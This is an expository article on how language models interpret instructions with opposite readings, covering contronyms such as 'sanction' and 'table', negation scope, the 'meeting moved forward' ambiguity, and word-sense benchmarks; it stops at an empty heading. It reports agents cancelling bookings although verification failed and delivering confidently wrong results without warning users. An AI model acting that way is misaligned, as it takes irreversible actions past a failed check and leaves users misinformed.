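# How language models resolve instructions that could mean their own opposite

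## How an instruction can have two opposite readings

Large language models take instructions in ordinary language, where a sentence can have more than one reading. The readings are usually so close that the choice hardly matters, but sometimes they call for opposite actions. To an AI purchasing agent, "Sanction the supplier" can mean approve the company or penalise it. "All files must not be deleted" can forbid deleting any file, or require only that at least one file be kept, in which case an agent clearing a disk may delete nearly everything.

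The two sentences are ambiguous for different reasons. "Sanction" has two opposite meanings, and linguists call such a word a contronym. The sentence about files is ambiguous in its negation scope, the part of the sentence that "not" applies to. If "all" and "not" apply in the order they appear (surface scope), every file is protected. If they apply in reverse order (inverse scope), the sentence forbids only deleting all of the files. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the proverb "All that glitters is not gold" as an example of the same structure. Hardly anyone takes the proverb to mean that nothing glittering is gold, and the entry makes the general point that a sentence can be ambiguous even when the speaker's meaning is clear. It also distinguishes ambiguity from missing detail: "I am going to visit one of my sisters" doesn't specify which sister, but it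 has only one meaning.

### Three situations that look alike

In an opposite-sense error, the model does the opposite of what the instruction's author meant. This can happen in three ways, which are hard to tell apart from the result alone.

(a) The wording allows both readings and the model picks the wrong one. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents with access to tools recognise when they should not act. Some instructions used verbs with more than one possible meaning, such as "finalize" (save a document or send it), "reconcile" (report a mismatch or start buying to fix it) and "clear" (archive, delete or publish). In the five such cases the paper describes, no model pointed out the problem to the user. Some outcomes were still harmless, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck". For example, Claude Opus 4.7 took "finalize" to mean save. One of the five cases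 does not fit this category because it asked for both the same cabin class and a different one, which no reading can satisfy.

Sometimes the wording allows only one reading and the model does the reverse. In the simplest case, it misses a "not". Researchers test for this with minimal pairs, which are two prompts that differ only in the feature being tested. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) gave search models two documents and two queries that differed only in a negation. It counted a success only if the model ranked the right document higher for both queries. A model that ignores the negation ranks the documents the same way both times, so it fails.

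Opposite readings are harder to identify when models act as agents. In one task from Liu and colleagues, the instruction was "do not cancel unless traveler verification succeeds", and the researchers made the verification tool return an error. Five of seven models cancelled the booking, but their behaviour differed beforehand, so a missed "not" may not explain every case. Claude Opus 4.7 looked up the traveller's account and treated that as verification, Claude Sonnet 4.6 verified nothing, and GPT-5.5 cancelled after calling the tool five times and getting an error each time. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, objects to single pass/fail labels because the same failing mark can reflect a lack of ability, an unclear policy, conflicting instructions or a broken tool.

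An instruction's literal meaning can be the opposite of what its author meant. For example, an engineer might reject an agent's reckless proposal by replying sarcastically, "Great idea, wipe the production database", which is literally a command to go ahead. Writers can also do this by accident when they lose count of several negatives.

The distinction affects what to fix. If a sentence is ambiguous, its author can reword it. If a model reverses a clear sentence, the model is at fault, although different wording may still make the mistake less likely. If the instruction is ironic, as with the engineer, the model errs by following the words exactly.

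### How a model arrives at one reading

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the example "The Earth revolves around the ...", where an effective model gives "sun" a high probability and unrelated words very low ones. Software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. That text includes the instruction, any earlier conversation, and everything the model has already written, so all of these affect which token comes next.

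Suppose an agent receives "Sanction the supplier" and has one tool that suspends suppliers and another that approves them. When it has to name a tool, the model might put 70% on "suspend" and 30% on "approve" (invented figures). If the software always takes the most likely token, the agent suspends the supplier every time. If the software draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, the agent approves the supplier in about three runs out of ten. Either way, the chosen token becomes part of the text, and the model writes the rest to fit it, including the reason on the form and the closing message to the user. The model never has to compare the two readings. The split in probability may be the only sign of the ambiguity, and users don't normally see it. A model that writes out its reasoning first may list both readings there, but only if such a list is a likely continuation.

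A model often represents more readings of a sentence than its output shows. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) found that models hold on to several interpretations of a half-finished sentence, and in *Trick or Neat* (2025), simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations could reliably detect ambiguous sentences. The 2024 paper stresses, however, that representing an ambiguity does not mean recognising it as one. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that even when models can recognise a query as ambiguous, they rarely ask about it. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) adds that a particular model may be able to produce only one of a question's several valid readings, which leaves it nothing to choose between.

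### A rule for choosing a reading

How should a reader choose, human or machine? Bayes' rule gives the standard answer:

P(reading | words, context) ∝ P(words | reading, context) × P(reading | context)

The left side is the probability that the author meant this reading, given the words and the situation. It is proportional to (∝) how likely the author was to choose these words to express this reading, multiplied by how likely the author was to want this reading in the first place.

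This example applies the rule with invented numbers. A supplier has failed two audits, and a manager writes "Sanction the supplier". Before reading the instruction, we put the chance that the manager wants a penalty at 80% and the chance that the manager wants approval at 20%. A manager who wants a penalty writes "sanction" 10% of the time and "suspend" or "fine" otherwise. One who wants approval writes "sanction" only 2% of the time and nearly always writes "approve". Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 for a penalty and 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 for approval. Dividing each by their sum gives about a 95% chance that the manager wants a penalty and a 5% chance that the manager wants approval.

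Now suppose the supplier is new, has passed every check and is awaiting a signature, so the context gives a 10% probability to a penalty and 90% to approval. The products become 0.01 and 0.018, or 36% and 64% when scaled to add up to 100%. The context now makes approval the likelier reading, but the word itself still favors a penalty, so a reader who picks approval will be wrong more than a third of the time. Whether to act on those odds depends on two things the rule doesn't cover: how much harm a mistake would do and whether the model can ask.

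*Plausibility guides interpretation*, a study of sentences such as "Every vote doesn't count", builds a version of this rule into a model of a human listener. In its example, there are three marbles, each red or blue, and a speaker says "Every marble isn't red". This can mean that none are red (the surface reading) or that not all are (the inverse reading). For each reading, the listener considers how likely each possible number of red marbles is and how likely a speaker would be to use the sentence to convey that number, then adds up the results. With the paper's settings, the probability of the inverse reading is about 43% if each marble has a 10% chance of being red, 79% at a 50% chance and 99% at 90%. The wording favours the surface reading, because "none" gives the exact number and so makes the sentence more useful to the speaker, but a listener who expects red marbles finds "none" hard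 to believe.

In transcripts of real conversation, the effect was weaker. When someone had just stated the positive version ("everything has moved to California"), people on average preferred the "not all" reading in 50 of 59 cases. A finer measure of what readers expected from the context was a statistically significant but weak predictor of their choices, so plausibility is one influence among several.

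Language models don't necessarily carry out this calculation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that predicting the next token well requires implicit inferences about the events that the text describes, and that a Bayesian description can be useful even for a system that only roughly fits it. There is some behavioural support for this view, although context helps only as far as it is a good guide to what the particular author means. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models followed building instructions that left out details. When one speaker's omissions could be filled in from context, the models chose the expected reading in 89% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. They still favoured the contextually plausible reading with another speaker for whom this inference often failed, but they also took some erratic actions.

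### What goes into an error rate

For situation (a), in which the wording really does allow both readings, the error rate is a product of three factors:

error rate = share of instructions with opposite readings × share of those in which context does not settle the matter × share of those in which the model then picks wrongly

If one instruction in 1,000 has opposite readings, context leaves 30% of these open, and the model picks wrongly in 40% of the open ones (all invented figures), the error rate is 0.001 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.00012, or 12 errors in 100,000 instructions. A service that handles a million instructions a day would make 120 such errors. This excludes any errors the model makes when context does settle the reading, which would add to the total. For contronyms, tests of word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which sense a word has in a given context, measure these additional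 errors.

Counts in collections of text measure how often opposite readings occur. *Plausibility guides interpretation* found 390 sentences of the "every ... not" type in about 9 million clauses of American radio and television talk, roughly one in 23,000. This count covers only one construction in speech, and few of the sentences were instructions, so the share among prompts could be quite different. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model labeled more than 75% of 500 real ChatGPT queries as underspecified, but this figure counts queries that lacked detail, which is far more common than having two opposite meanings.

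Researchers test how often context settles the meaning by showing people each sentence in its surrounding text. Average ratings clearly favored the surface reading for 12% of the 390 sentences and the inverse reading for 38%, and fell in between for the other half. Individual readers were seldom torn, since 82% of single ratings lay in the outer quarters of the scale. Much of the ambiguity therefore showed up as disagreement between people who each saw one fairly clear meaning, which helps explain how an author can write such a sentence without noticing the ambiguity. The task was hard, and only 53% of participants passed both control questions. The researchers removed the rest, but some of the spread in ratings may still be noise.

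Model tests address the last factor, mostly indirectly. *AM-Bench* (2026) runs the same task in a fully specified version and in versions whose goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing. Liu and colleagues pair each clear task with one that a model should decline or ask about. The 17 models handled both versions correctly in 19% (GPT-4o) to 53% (GLM-5) of the ambiguous-action pairs. These scores don't measure how often models pick the wrong reading, because a model that goes ahead and happens to pick the intended reading also fails. Even if they did, multiplying the published figures together would be a mistake, because the figures describe different sentences and tasks.

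### Why opposite readings cost more than vagueness

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a term has several discrete meanings, from vagueness, where a term has one meaning with a blurred edge, as with "tall". A model that misjudges a vague instruction tends to be only partly wrong. If someone asks an agent to delete "old" logs, meaning those over 90 days old, and it deletes those over 60, most of the work is still right. But if an instruction could mean either suspending a supplier or approving it, a model that guesses wrong does harm as well as leaving the job undone.

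A result can also be well formed when it follows the wrong reading. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) uses the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may limit both genres or only the thrillers. Each reading yields a complete database query, and the two queries differ only in a pair of brackets. A check that the code runs would pass either one. Similarly, a check of a letter's tone and address would pass a letter that suspends the wrong supplier.

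Users also have trouble noticing when a model has guessed at an instruction's meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues observe that users often treat a model's output as the final answer because it is polished and confidently written. Liu and colleagues found that in 20% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it went ahead without warning anyone and left the user with what they call a "confidently wrong deliverable". Correct guesses also hide the ambiguity. If an agent takes "finalize" to mean save, as the user intended, the user has no reason to reword the instruction, and the next agent to receive it may take it to mean send.

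## Words with two opposite senses, such as "sanction" and "dust"

According to an old story, Cicero declared *tollendum esse Octavium*. The Latin verb *tollere* means to lift up or to get rid of, so he could have meant that the young Octavius, later the emperor Augustus, should be promoted or that he should be removed. Bunčić (2004), in *Intralingual and crosslinguistic enantiosemy as a communicative problem*, cites this as an early case of enantiosemy, another term for contronymy. It is clear from the grammar that someone must do something about Octavius, and only the verb is ambiguous, as in "Sanction the supplier".

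It is unclear whether the two senses of such a word are ever exact negations of each other. In 2018 the linguist Ian Joo asked a mailing list for any word that could mean both X and not-X, such as a verb meaning both "go" and "not go". Vincent (2018), replying in *Does bipolar polysemy exist?*, offered "sanction", with the senses "permit" and "forbid". But a company that penalises a supplier does more than refuse permission, and it could also neither permit nor penalise. This is worse for an agent than a plain negation, because an agent that misread "go" as "not go" would at least stand still, while it would act on either reading of "sanction".

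Karaman (2009), in *Contronymy in Turkish*, counts any word with two contradictory senses as a contronym and distinguishes five kinds of contradiction. In the first three, the senses simply exclude each other (*avlanmak*, to hunt or to be hunted), lie on a scale (*son*, latest or final), or divide the possibilities in two (walking "around" a garden, inside the fence or outside it). The other two kinds probably cause most of the trouble in instructions, because they often involve verbs of action. Their senses either run in opposite directions, as with *taşınmak*, to move in or to move out, or name opposite ends of a process, as in the Turkish for "my wisdom tooth has come through", which can also mean that it has come out.

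### Where contronyms come from

Shmelev (2012), in *Cognitive and Communicative Sources of Enantiosemy*, argues that contronyms arise in regular and partly predictable ways. Many name an event with two opposite participants. French *louer* means both to rent out and to hire, Russian *odolzhit'* means both to lend and to borrow, and English "lease" and "rent" work the same way. An AI agent told to "lease the warehouse" could make its company either the landlord or the tenant.

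Other contronyms come from similar actions with opposite results. A strong draught can kindle a fire or put it out, and Russian *zadut'* can mean either to blow out a candle or to fire up a blast furnace. Russian *vyvesti* means to breed when used of rabbits and to exterminate when used of cockroaches. The object usually indicates the sense, though a gardener whose lettuces are being eaten might use the verb of rabbits to mean exterminate.

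Sarcastic use can also give a phrase a second meaning. The Russian phrase *ochen' nuzhno*, literally "very necessary", is so common as a sarcastic refusal that dictionaries list "there is no need" as a meaning. The engineer's sarcastic order to wipe the database has its reversed meaning only on that occasion. Implications can become meanings in a similar way. Doing a thing again can imply repeating it or replacing it, so *perepisat'* means either to copy a text out or to write it afresh. English "redo the report" is ambiguous in the same way, but less severely.

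Words for space become contronyms when people use them for time, because both the past and the future can lie "ahead". In Russian, a session moved two hours *vpered* ("forward") may start earlier or later. English has the same ambiguity when people move a meeting "forward", and psychologists have studied it in detail.

English also has verbs made from nouns, such as "dust", "seed" and "skin", that can mean either putting on or taking off the substance or part that the noun names. Dziedziul (2018), in *Contronymy and Semantic Primes*, compares "John skinned the banana" with "John skinned the sofa". John removes the banana's skin but adds one to the sofa, though the two sentences have the same grammar. Naming the tool he used wouldn't necessarily show which meaning was intended. The reader has to know what people usually do to bananas and sofas, and even that knowledge can mislead, since John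 might be stripping the leather off an old sofa. Peggy Parish's children's book *Amelia Bedelia* (1963) uses this ambiguity for a joke in which a housekeeper told to dust the furniture sprinkles powder all over it.

Sometimes the two senses belong to different dialects. To table a motion means to put it up for discussion in Britain but to postpone discussion in the United States, and Canadians use both senses. The word causes little trouble within either of the first two countries, but a model takes instructions from users in both. The rest of the sentence may not show which sense is meant, because motions, chairs and votes feature in meetings in both countries.

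### Contronyms likely to turn up in instructions

The instructions in this table are invented. Those in the third column contain enough context to choose between the word's two senses, but those in the last column are ambiguous unless the reader has other information.

| Word | Opposite readings | Context that settles it | Context that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| sanction | approve / penalise | Sanction the supplier for its late deliveries | Sanction the supplier after the review |
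| table | discuss now / postpone | Table the motion until March | Table the motion at today's meeting |
| lease, rent | let out / take on | Rent the flat to a student | Rent the flat from June |
| drop | release / abandon | Drop the feature, since nobody uses it | Drop the new feature on Friday |
| dust | remove dust / apply powder | Dust the bookshelves | Dust the tomato plants |
| seed | sow / take the seeds out | Seed the lawn | Seed the tomatoes on Friday (to a farm that also makes sauce) |
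| clip | attach / cut off | Clip the receipt to the form | Clip the label before posting the coat |
| screen | show / hide | Screen the bins from the street | Screen the artwork during the reception |
| unpacked | still full / already emptied | Open the unpacked boxes and list what is inside | Move the unpacked boxes to the basement |
| peruse | read closely / skim | Peruse the contract clause by clause | Peruse the contract before I sign |
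| oversight | supervision / failure to notice | Describe the board's oversight of the merger | Mention the board's oversight in the minutes |
| periodic | at regular intervals / now and then | Run periodic backups, every Sunday at 2 a.m. | Run periodic checks |
| inflammable | catches fire easily / does not burn | Keep inflammable liquids away from heat | Put the inflammable boxes on the top shelf |
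| move forward | earlier / later | Move the meeting forward two days, to Monday | Move the meeting forward two days |

A reason or a recipient ("for its late deliveries", "to a student") usually shows which sense is meant, but a date usually doesn't, because both actions happen on some date. "Inflammable" is a special case because the sense "does not burn" began as a mistake about the prefix "in-". Many readers make this mistake, and Dziedziul notes that safety labels often print "flammable" beside the word for that reason.

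### Why contronyms rarely mislead native speakers

Contronyms are less dangerous in conversation than they look in the table. Bunčić holds that they hardly interfere with communication between native speakers, because the two senses usually belong to different situations and a listener can rule one of them out. People also express almost everything several times over in speech, so a listener can often reconstruct even a word that was inaudible. And speakers who share a language with their listeners avoid misleading phrases almost by instinct, writers even more so. Shmelev makes the related point that if a word regularly had opposite senses in the same contexts, it would be hard to see how native speakers could tell which one applied.

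These protections fail between languages. Czech *čerstvý chléb* is fresh bread, while Polish *czerstwy chleb* is stale bread. Russian *zapomnit'* means to memorise, and Polish *zapomnieć* means to forget. Learners miss many details of what people say, so they lose the redundancy. They also don't know which sense goes with which situation, so they guess from a similar word in their own language. Native speakers can't avoid the misunderstanding unless they know the word could cause it.

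Context doesn't keep learners from confusing opposites either, and Bunčić's reason for this also weakens the claim that context protects native speakers. Opposites share an element of meaning, so they appear in the same contexts. A sentence about buying bread, for example, could contain either "fresh" or "stale". The same is true of opposite senses within one language, since suppliers, audits and committees come up in connection with both approvals and penalties. Native speakers therefore avoid confusion mainly because they habitually use each sense in its own kind of situation. That habit is much stronger for some words, such as "dust", which nearly always means removing dust when used indoors, than for others, such as "sanction", which can have either sense in the same office.

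Bunčić and Shmelev argue from examples and don't count misunderstandings, so their evidence leaves out any that nobody noticed. Dziedziul gives sentences in which the immediate context doesn't help at all to identify the intended sense, such as "Y is screened". Another, "Periodic outbreaks of the disease are inevitable", takes some knowledge of epidemics to interpret, because its wording doesn't rule out outbreaks at fixed intervals.

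### What a short prompt leaves out

A short prompt to a language model provides some of these protections better than others. Vocabulary is the smallest problem, because both senses of "sanction" appear many times in a large model's training text. The model doesn't have to guess from resemblances as a learner does, but it can still pick the wrong sense.

A language model usually sees little of the situation in which an instruction was written. A colleague who reads "Sanction the supplier" may remember last week's failed audit, but a model can use the audit only if its input mentions it. An agent's tools supply some context. If the agent can suspend suppliers but not approve them, it can carry out only one reading. But the author may have meant the other one and sent the instruction to the wrong agent.

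Longer instructions have more room for clues to which sense is meant. "Sanction the supplier" is too short to show whether "sanction" means approve or penalize. Adding "and tell them how to appeal" makes it clear that the supplier is being penalized, because those words would make little sense after an approval.

Writers can avoid an ambiguous word only if they notice its other sense. Someone who has spent all morning on failed audits may write "sanction" to mean "penalize" without thinking of "approve". Dialect makes this worse, since an American may not know that "table" in London means to put something up for discussion rather than postpone it. Many people also write prompts in a second language, and they can make the errors between languages that Bunčić describes. Polish *absolutnie*, used as a reply, means "absolutely not". If an agent asks a Polish user whether to delete some records,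 and the user types "Absolutely" with *absolutnie* in mind, the agent would delete records the user wanted to keep.

### "The meeting has been moved forward two days"

Native speakers can also fail to agree on a sentence in their own language. In 1998 the psychologists McGlone and Harding told people that next Wednesday's meeting had moved forward two days, and asked which day it was on now. With no further context, about 54% of English speakers answer Friday and 46% Monday, according to a 2018 meta-analysis cited by Winter and Duffy (2020), in *Can co-speech gestures alone carry the mental time line?*

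Boroditsky, Ramscar and Frank (2001), in *The Roles of Body and Mind in Abstract Thought*, explain the split by two metaphors. In the first, people move through time towards the future, as in "we are approaching the deadline". Forward is then the direction people are travelling, so the meeting moves to Friday. In the second, people stand still while events come towards them, as in "the deadline is approaching". Forward is then the direction the events are travelling, so the meeting moves closer, to Monday.

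What readers are thinking about affects which metaphor they use. Boroditsky and colleagues put the question to 333 people at San Francisco airport. Of those who had just flown in, 76% answered Friday, compared with 62% of those waiting to depart and 51% of those waiting to meet someone. Passengers and people meeting them may differ in other ways, but a paper questionnaire for 239 students gave a similar result. After imagining that they were riding an office chair along a track, 57% said Friday, compared with 33% of those who had imagined pulling the chair towards them. Whether people actually rode or pulled a chair made no difference (55% and 58% said Friday), so the researchers concluded that the effect comes from thinking about motion and not from moving.

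The day of the week also seems to affect how people answer. In *The Effects of Day of the Week on Temporal Ambiguity Resolution*, which had 208 participants in the United States, 53% of the people asked on a Monday answered Friday, compared with 71% of those asked on a Friday. A flight or a weekday changes the reader's answer, but neither is evidence of what the author meant.

The wording also affects the answer. Feist and Duffy (2015), in *Moving beyond 'Next Wednesday'*, had 108 British students imagine an email about the meeting. When a colleague had written to them that "she" had moved it, 75% answered Monday, compared with 44% when they had moved it and were telling a colleague. Replacing "forward" with "backward" does not remove the ambiguity. Across nine verbs, 360 university administrators in Britain gave more Monday answers to "forward" than to "backward". Winter and Duffy found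 the reverse among Americans recruited online, with 86% answering Monday for "backward" and 56% for "forward". The two studies differed in country and in the verbs they used, so it is hard to know what caused the reversal.

In some languages, most speakers choose the same day. Feist and Duffy (2023), in *To each their own*, report that over 80% of Swedish speakers choose Friday, while over 85% of Mandarin speakers and up to 95% of Standard German speakers choose Monday. Small changes in translation can matter as much as the language. In Swiss German, 59% of people chose Monday with one version and 89% with another. *Moving Forward in Space and Time* offers a rival explanation that may fit these differences better, in which "forward" depends on a frame of reference that can point towards the future or towards the start of a sequence of events. Speakers of a language can settle on one frame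 by convention, but English speakers haven't.

A writer's first language may also affect how they use "forward" in English. *Does L1 Influence Time Perception in L2?* (van der Burgt, 2025) reports that in Lai and Boroditsky's (2013) *The Immediate and Chronic Influence of Spatio-Temporal Metaphors on the Mental Representations of Time*, 68% of English speakers, 38% of Mandarin–English bilinguals and none of the Mandarin speakers answered Friday. Van der Burgt put the English sentence to native speakers of Dutch and of Mandarin. She predicted that the Dutch group would answer like native English speakers and the Mandarin group would not, but found the opposite. A model that knows where a user comes from therefore still can't safely infer the day.

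No published study seems to test language models on the meeting question. Zhang and Rayz (2025) come closest, in *Temporal Understanding under Deictic Frame of Reference*. They gave four models a timeline and a date to treat as "now", then asked them to rate from 0 to 1 how close each event was to the present. Ratings peaked at the present and fell off on both sides, much as one would expect from a person, although some models became erratic beyond 50 years. A model can do this well without consistently reading "forward" as either earlier or later. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) compares people with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but on illusions about how time passes in stories.

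Suppose writers mean Friday 54% of the time and Monday 46% of the time, the same proportions in which readers interpret the phrase. An assistant that always chose Friday would put 46 of every 100 meetings on the wrong day, and one that always chose Monday would misplace 54. Matching the human split by picking Friday at random 54% of the time would be no improvement, because the assistant would be right only about half the time (0.54 × 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 0.50). To do better, it needs evidence about what the author means, such as a deadline on Tuesday, a public holiday on Friday, or an answer to the question "Monday or Friday?" The author can prevent the problem by naming the new day.

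## How well models choose between senses of a word

For most ambiguous words, the rest of the sentence shows which sense the writer meant. In the standard test of word sense disambiguation, a system receives a sentence, one word from it and that word's dictionary definitions, and has to pick the definition that fits. The definitions usually come from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English that divides words into very fine senses.

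Language models are now good at choosing the right sense of a word. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, and the best picked the right definition for 95.6% of words. No published test seems to cover contronyms as a group, so nobody knows how often models take words like "sanction" in the opposite sense, but the general results give some idea of where to expect errors.

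### Picking a definition from a list

*Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 language models with specialised software on choosing the right sense of a word in a sentence. One sentence was "I heard parts of the building above my head cracking", and the definitions of "building" included a structure with a roof and walls, the act of constructing something, and the people inside. On the main set of 4,917 items, GPT-4o scored 82.3 out of 100 with no worked examples and 83.2 with three, while ConSeC, the best specialised system, scored 83.0. Always picking a word's most frequent sense scored 65.2, and only the smallest language model did worse.

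The language models did better than specialised systems on unfamiliar material. On 370 items from 42 subject areas, GPT-4o scored 76.8 and ConSeC 56.6. On 476 hard items, GPT-4o scored only 45.6 and ConSeC 7.4, but this comparison is unfair because the set consists of items that specialised systems had already got wrong.

GPT-4o scored 85.6 on nouns but 74.5 on verbs, which matters for instructions because the word that determines what an agent does is usually a verb. The gap probably comes partly from WordNet, which splits common verbs into many senses. Adding the sentences before and after made little difference to most models, presumably because the original sentence already contained enough clues, but a three-word instruction may not contain enough.

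Scores also depended on how the researchers presented the question. The best and worst of 20 prompt wordings differed by about 5 points on average, and shuffling the definitions lowered the average score from 76.5 to 74.7. Some models, especially the smallest, favoured definitions near the top of the list.

### Many of the errors are harmless

On a sample of 400 items, a human expert chose the correct sense 91.25% of the time and GPT-4o 82.5%. Meconi and colleagues then sorted the mistakes into serious ones, which an expert would be unlikely to make, and borderline ones, which arose because WordNet divides senses so finely. Of GPT-4o's 70 mistakes, 25 were serious, compared with 2 of the expert's 35. In one serious mistake, GPT-4o read "started to cross the street" using the sense of "start" that means to jump in surprise.

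By 2026, the remaining errors were often in the answer key. Philippov and colleagues had three lexicographers review suspicious items, then changed 211 answers and removed 56 items. Even these experts agreed only moderately on the hard items (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Merging WordNet's fine-grained senses into broader ones raised both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy. With three of the four ways of merging, a top model was statistically indistinguishable from the experts.

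An error rate made up largely of borderline cases is a poor guide to how well models handle contronyms. A model that confuses two closely related senses of "principle" will usually do the same thing either way, but confusing the two senses of "sanction" (approve and penalize) changes the action every time.

### Explaining a word freely

Meconi and colleagues also let GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B answer in their own words, and an expert judged the results. On words from the main set:

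| Task | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Write a dictionary-style definition | 90% | 85% |
| Explain the word as used in the sentence | 96% | 96% |
| Write three new sentences using the same sense | 93% | 93% |

The figures for definitions include definitions that were too specific but showed that the model had the right sense. The figures for new sentences include sets that closely copied the pattern of the original, which made up about a third of the total. Some failures were plain misreadings. For example, when asked for new sentences about "ringers", meaning people who ring church bells, GPT-4o wrote about ringers at a chess board.

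Models scored higher when they explained a word's meaning than when they chose a sense from a list, but this doesn't necessarily mean they understood the words better. A loose explanation can fit several closely related senses, so it avoids errors in choosing between them. With a contronym, a loose explanation could hide that the model misunderstood the word as its opposite. For example, "take official action on the supplier" sounds like a reasonable explanation of "sanction the supplier", but it fits both approval and punishment.

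### The pull of the more frequent sense

*Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (Navigli, 2026) surveys the field and finds that models still do worst on less frequent senses, because they tend to default to a word's more common meanings. Some of the evidence comes from translation, where a system has to choose one sense. The DiBiMT benchmark pairs English sentences, each containing an ambiguous word, with human-checked good and bad translations of that word. GPT-4 gave a good translation about 70% of the time on average, and about 60% in some languages.

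Another experiment in the survey replaced the ambiguous word with an invented one, so that only the context indicated the meaning. GPT-4's accuracy fell from about 70% to about 56%, which suggests it had probably been relying in part on what it had learned about the word itself. People might also find this version harder.

Relying on frequency is often reasonable, since Bayes' rule includes how likely each reading was before considering the context. But it can mislead a model when the writer uses a word differently from most of the training text. If that text contains more American than British English, as seems likely, a model asked by a British committee to "table" an item could lean towards postponing it, when the committee wants to put it forward for discussion.

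A good overall score can hide this bias. Suppose that "dust" means remove dust in 90% of instructions and apply powder in 10% (invented figures). A model that is always right about the first sense and right half the time about the second scores 95%. A household would never notice a problem, but a plant nursery that dusts its tomatoes against mildew would find half of those instructions reversed. Such errors can also be harder to spot than confusion between senses that aren't opposites, because the wrong action can look normal, while the other kind of mistake often produces obvious nonsense.

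Most of Navigli's evidence concerns GPT-4o and older models, and newer scores put an upper limit on how strong the bias can still be. Always choosing a word's most frequent sense is right for about 65% of the words in the standard test, so the other 35% are used in a rarer sense. The best 2026 model gets 4.4% of all words wrong. Even if all those errors fell on words used in a rarer sense, it would misread only about 13% of those words. The same calculation gives 51% for GPT-4o. These limits are rough because the answer key changed between the two studies, and they are averages, so the rate for a particular word could be much higher.

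### Misleading words nearby

Context can also point to the wrong sense. Ballout, Dedert and colleagues (2024), in *FOOL ME IF YOU CAN!*, tested this with 20 nouns that each had two unrelated senses, such as "apple" the fruit and Apple the company. They began with ordinary sentences ("An apple is a refreshing snack on a hot summer day"), then added an adjective that suited either the intended sense ("a crisp apple") or the other one ("an innovative apple"). They also wrote realistic sentences with misleading context, such as "Holding an apple, I scrolled through news about rival tech companies". The models had to choose between the two senses, so guessing would be right about half the time.

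| Model | Ordinary sentence | Fitting adjective | Misleading adjective | Realistic misleading context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98.1 | 99.0 | 78.6 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.8 | 99.9 | 90.7 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 99.9 | 86.0 | 95.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.6 | 99.0 | 79.0 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99.4 | 99.8 | 90.7 | 89.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 98.7 | 99.3 | 82.0 | 71.4 |

Adding a single adjective lowered GPT-4o's score by almost 14 points, although few people would write a phrase like "an innovative apple". The last column is closer to real use, and in it the weaker models lost over 25 points while GPT-4o lost about 4. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

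A newer kind of test uses degrees of plausibility instead of a single right answer. For SemEval-2026 Task 5, a competition for research teams, people read five-sentence stories containing an ambiguous word and rated how plausible a given sense was from 1 to 5. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.73 between GPT-4o's ratings and people's, so the model followed human judgement fairly well but far from perfectly when the context left some doubt.

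The error analysis by Ballout and colleagues is probably the part of their paper most relevant to contronyms. Models did well on "Java", because people write about the island and the programming language in completely different contexts. The models did worse on "gum", because both chewing gum and the gums of the mouth come up in sentences about mouths and chewing. Contronyms are more like "gum", because their opposite senses tend to share a topic.

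### Where in the network a sense is settled

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) examines the internal representations of GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, for every token. The researchers took pairs of sentences that used a word in different senses, such as a grizzly "bear" and a woman who couldn't "bear" her grief. After each layer, they measured the angle between the word's two vectors, then converted each vector into a prediction of the next token and measured how much the two predictions differed.

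The vectors moved apart and then partly came back together. In Qwen, the median distance between them was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late layers, where 0 means they point in the same direction. The predictions, however, kept diverging through the late layers. Fairly similar vectors can therefore still lead to very different predictions, so a researcher who compared only the late vectors would underestimate how well the model separates the senses.

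To find out which layers affect the output, the researchers copied a word's vector from one sentence into the other and let the model continue. They then checked how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the vector came from. In Qwen, the match was about 24% after a swap in the early layers, 66% to 69% in the middle layers and 95% in the late layers. The late figure is high partly because few layers remain in which the original sentence can change the prediction. The middle figure is more informative, and suggests that the model works out the sense gradually, with much of this happening by the middle of the network. No single layer seems to determine the sense, and switching off single layers affected the three models differently.

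The study can't show how often models choose the wrong sense, because it kept only pairs for which a model's predictions already differed. It also looked only at the vector for the ambiguous word, which can't reflect anything that comes later because these models read from left to right. In "Sanction the supplier for its late deliveries", the reason comes after the verb, so the model has to combine the two at a later word.

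The test words included a few contronyms. One set of sentences used "clip" for holding papers together and for cutting an article out of a newspaper, but the researchers didn't report separate results for that set. "Table" appeared as furniture and as postponing a discussion, but not in the British sense of proposing something for discussion.

### What general scores allow one to infer

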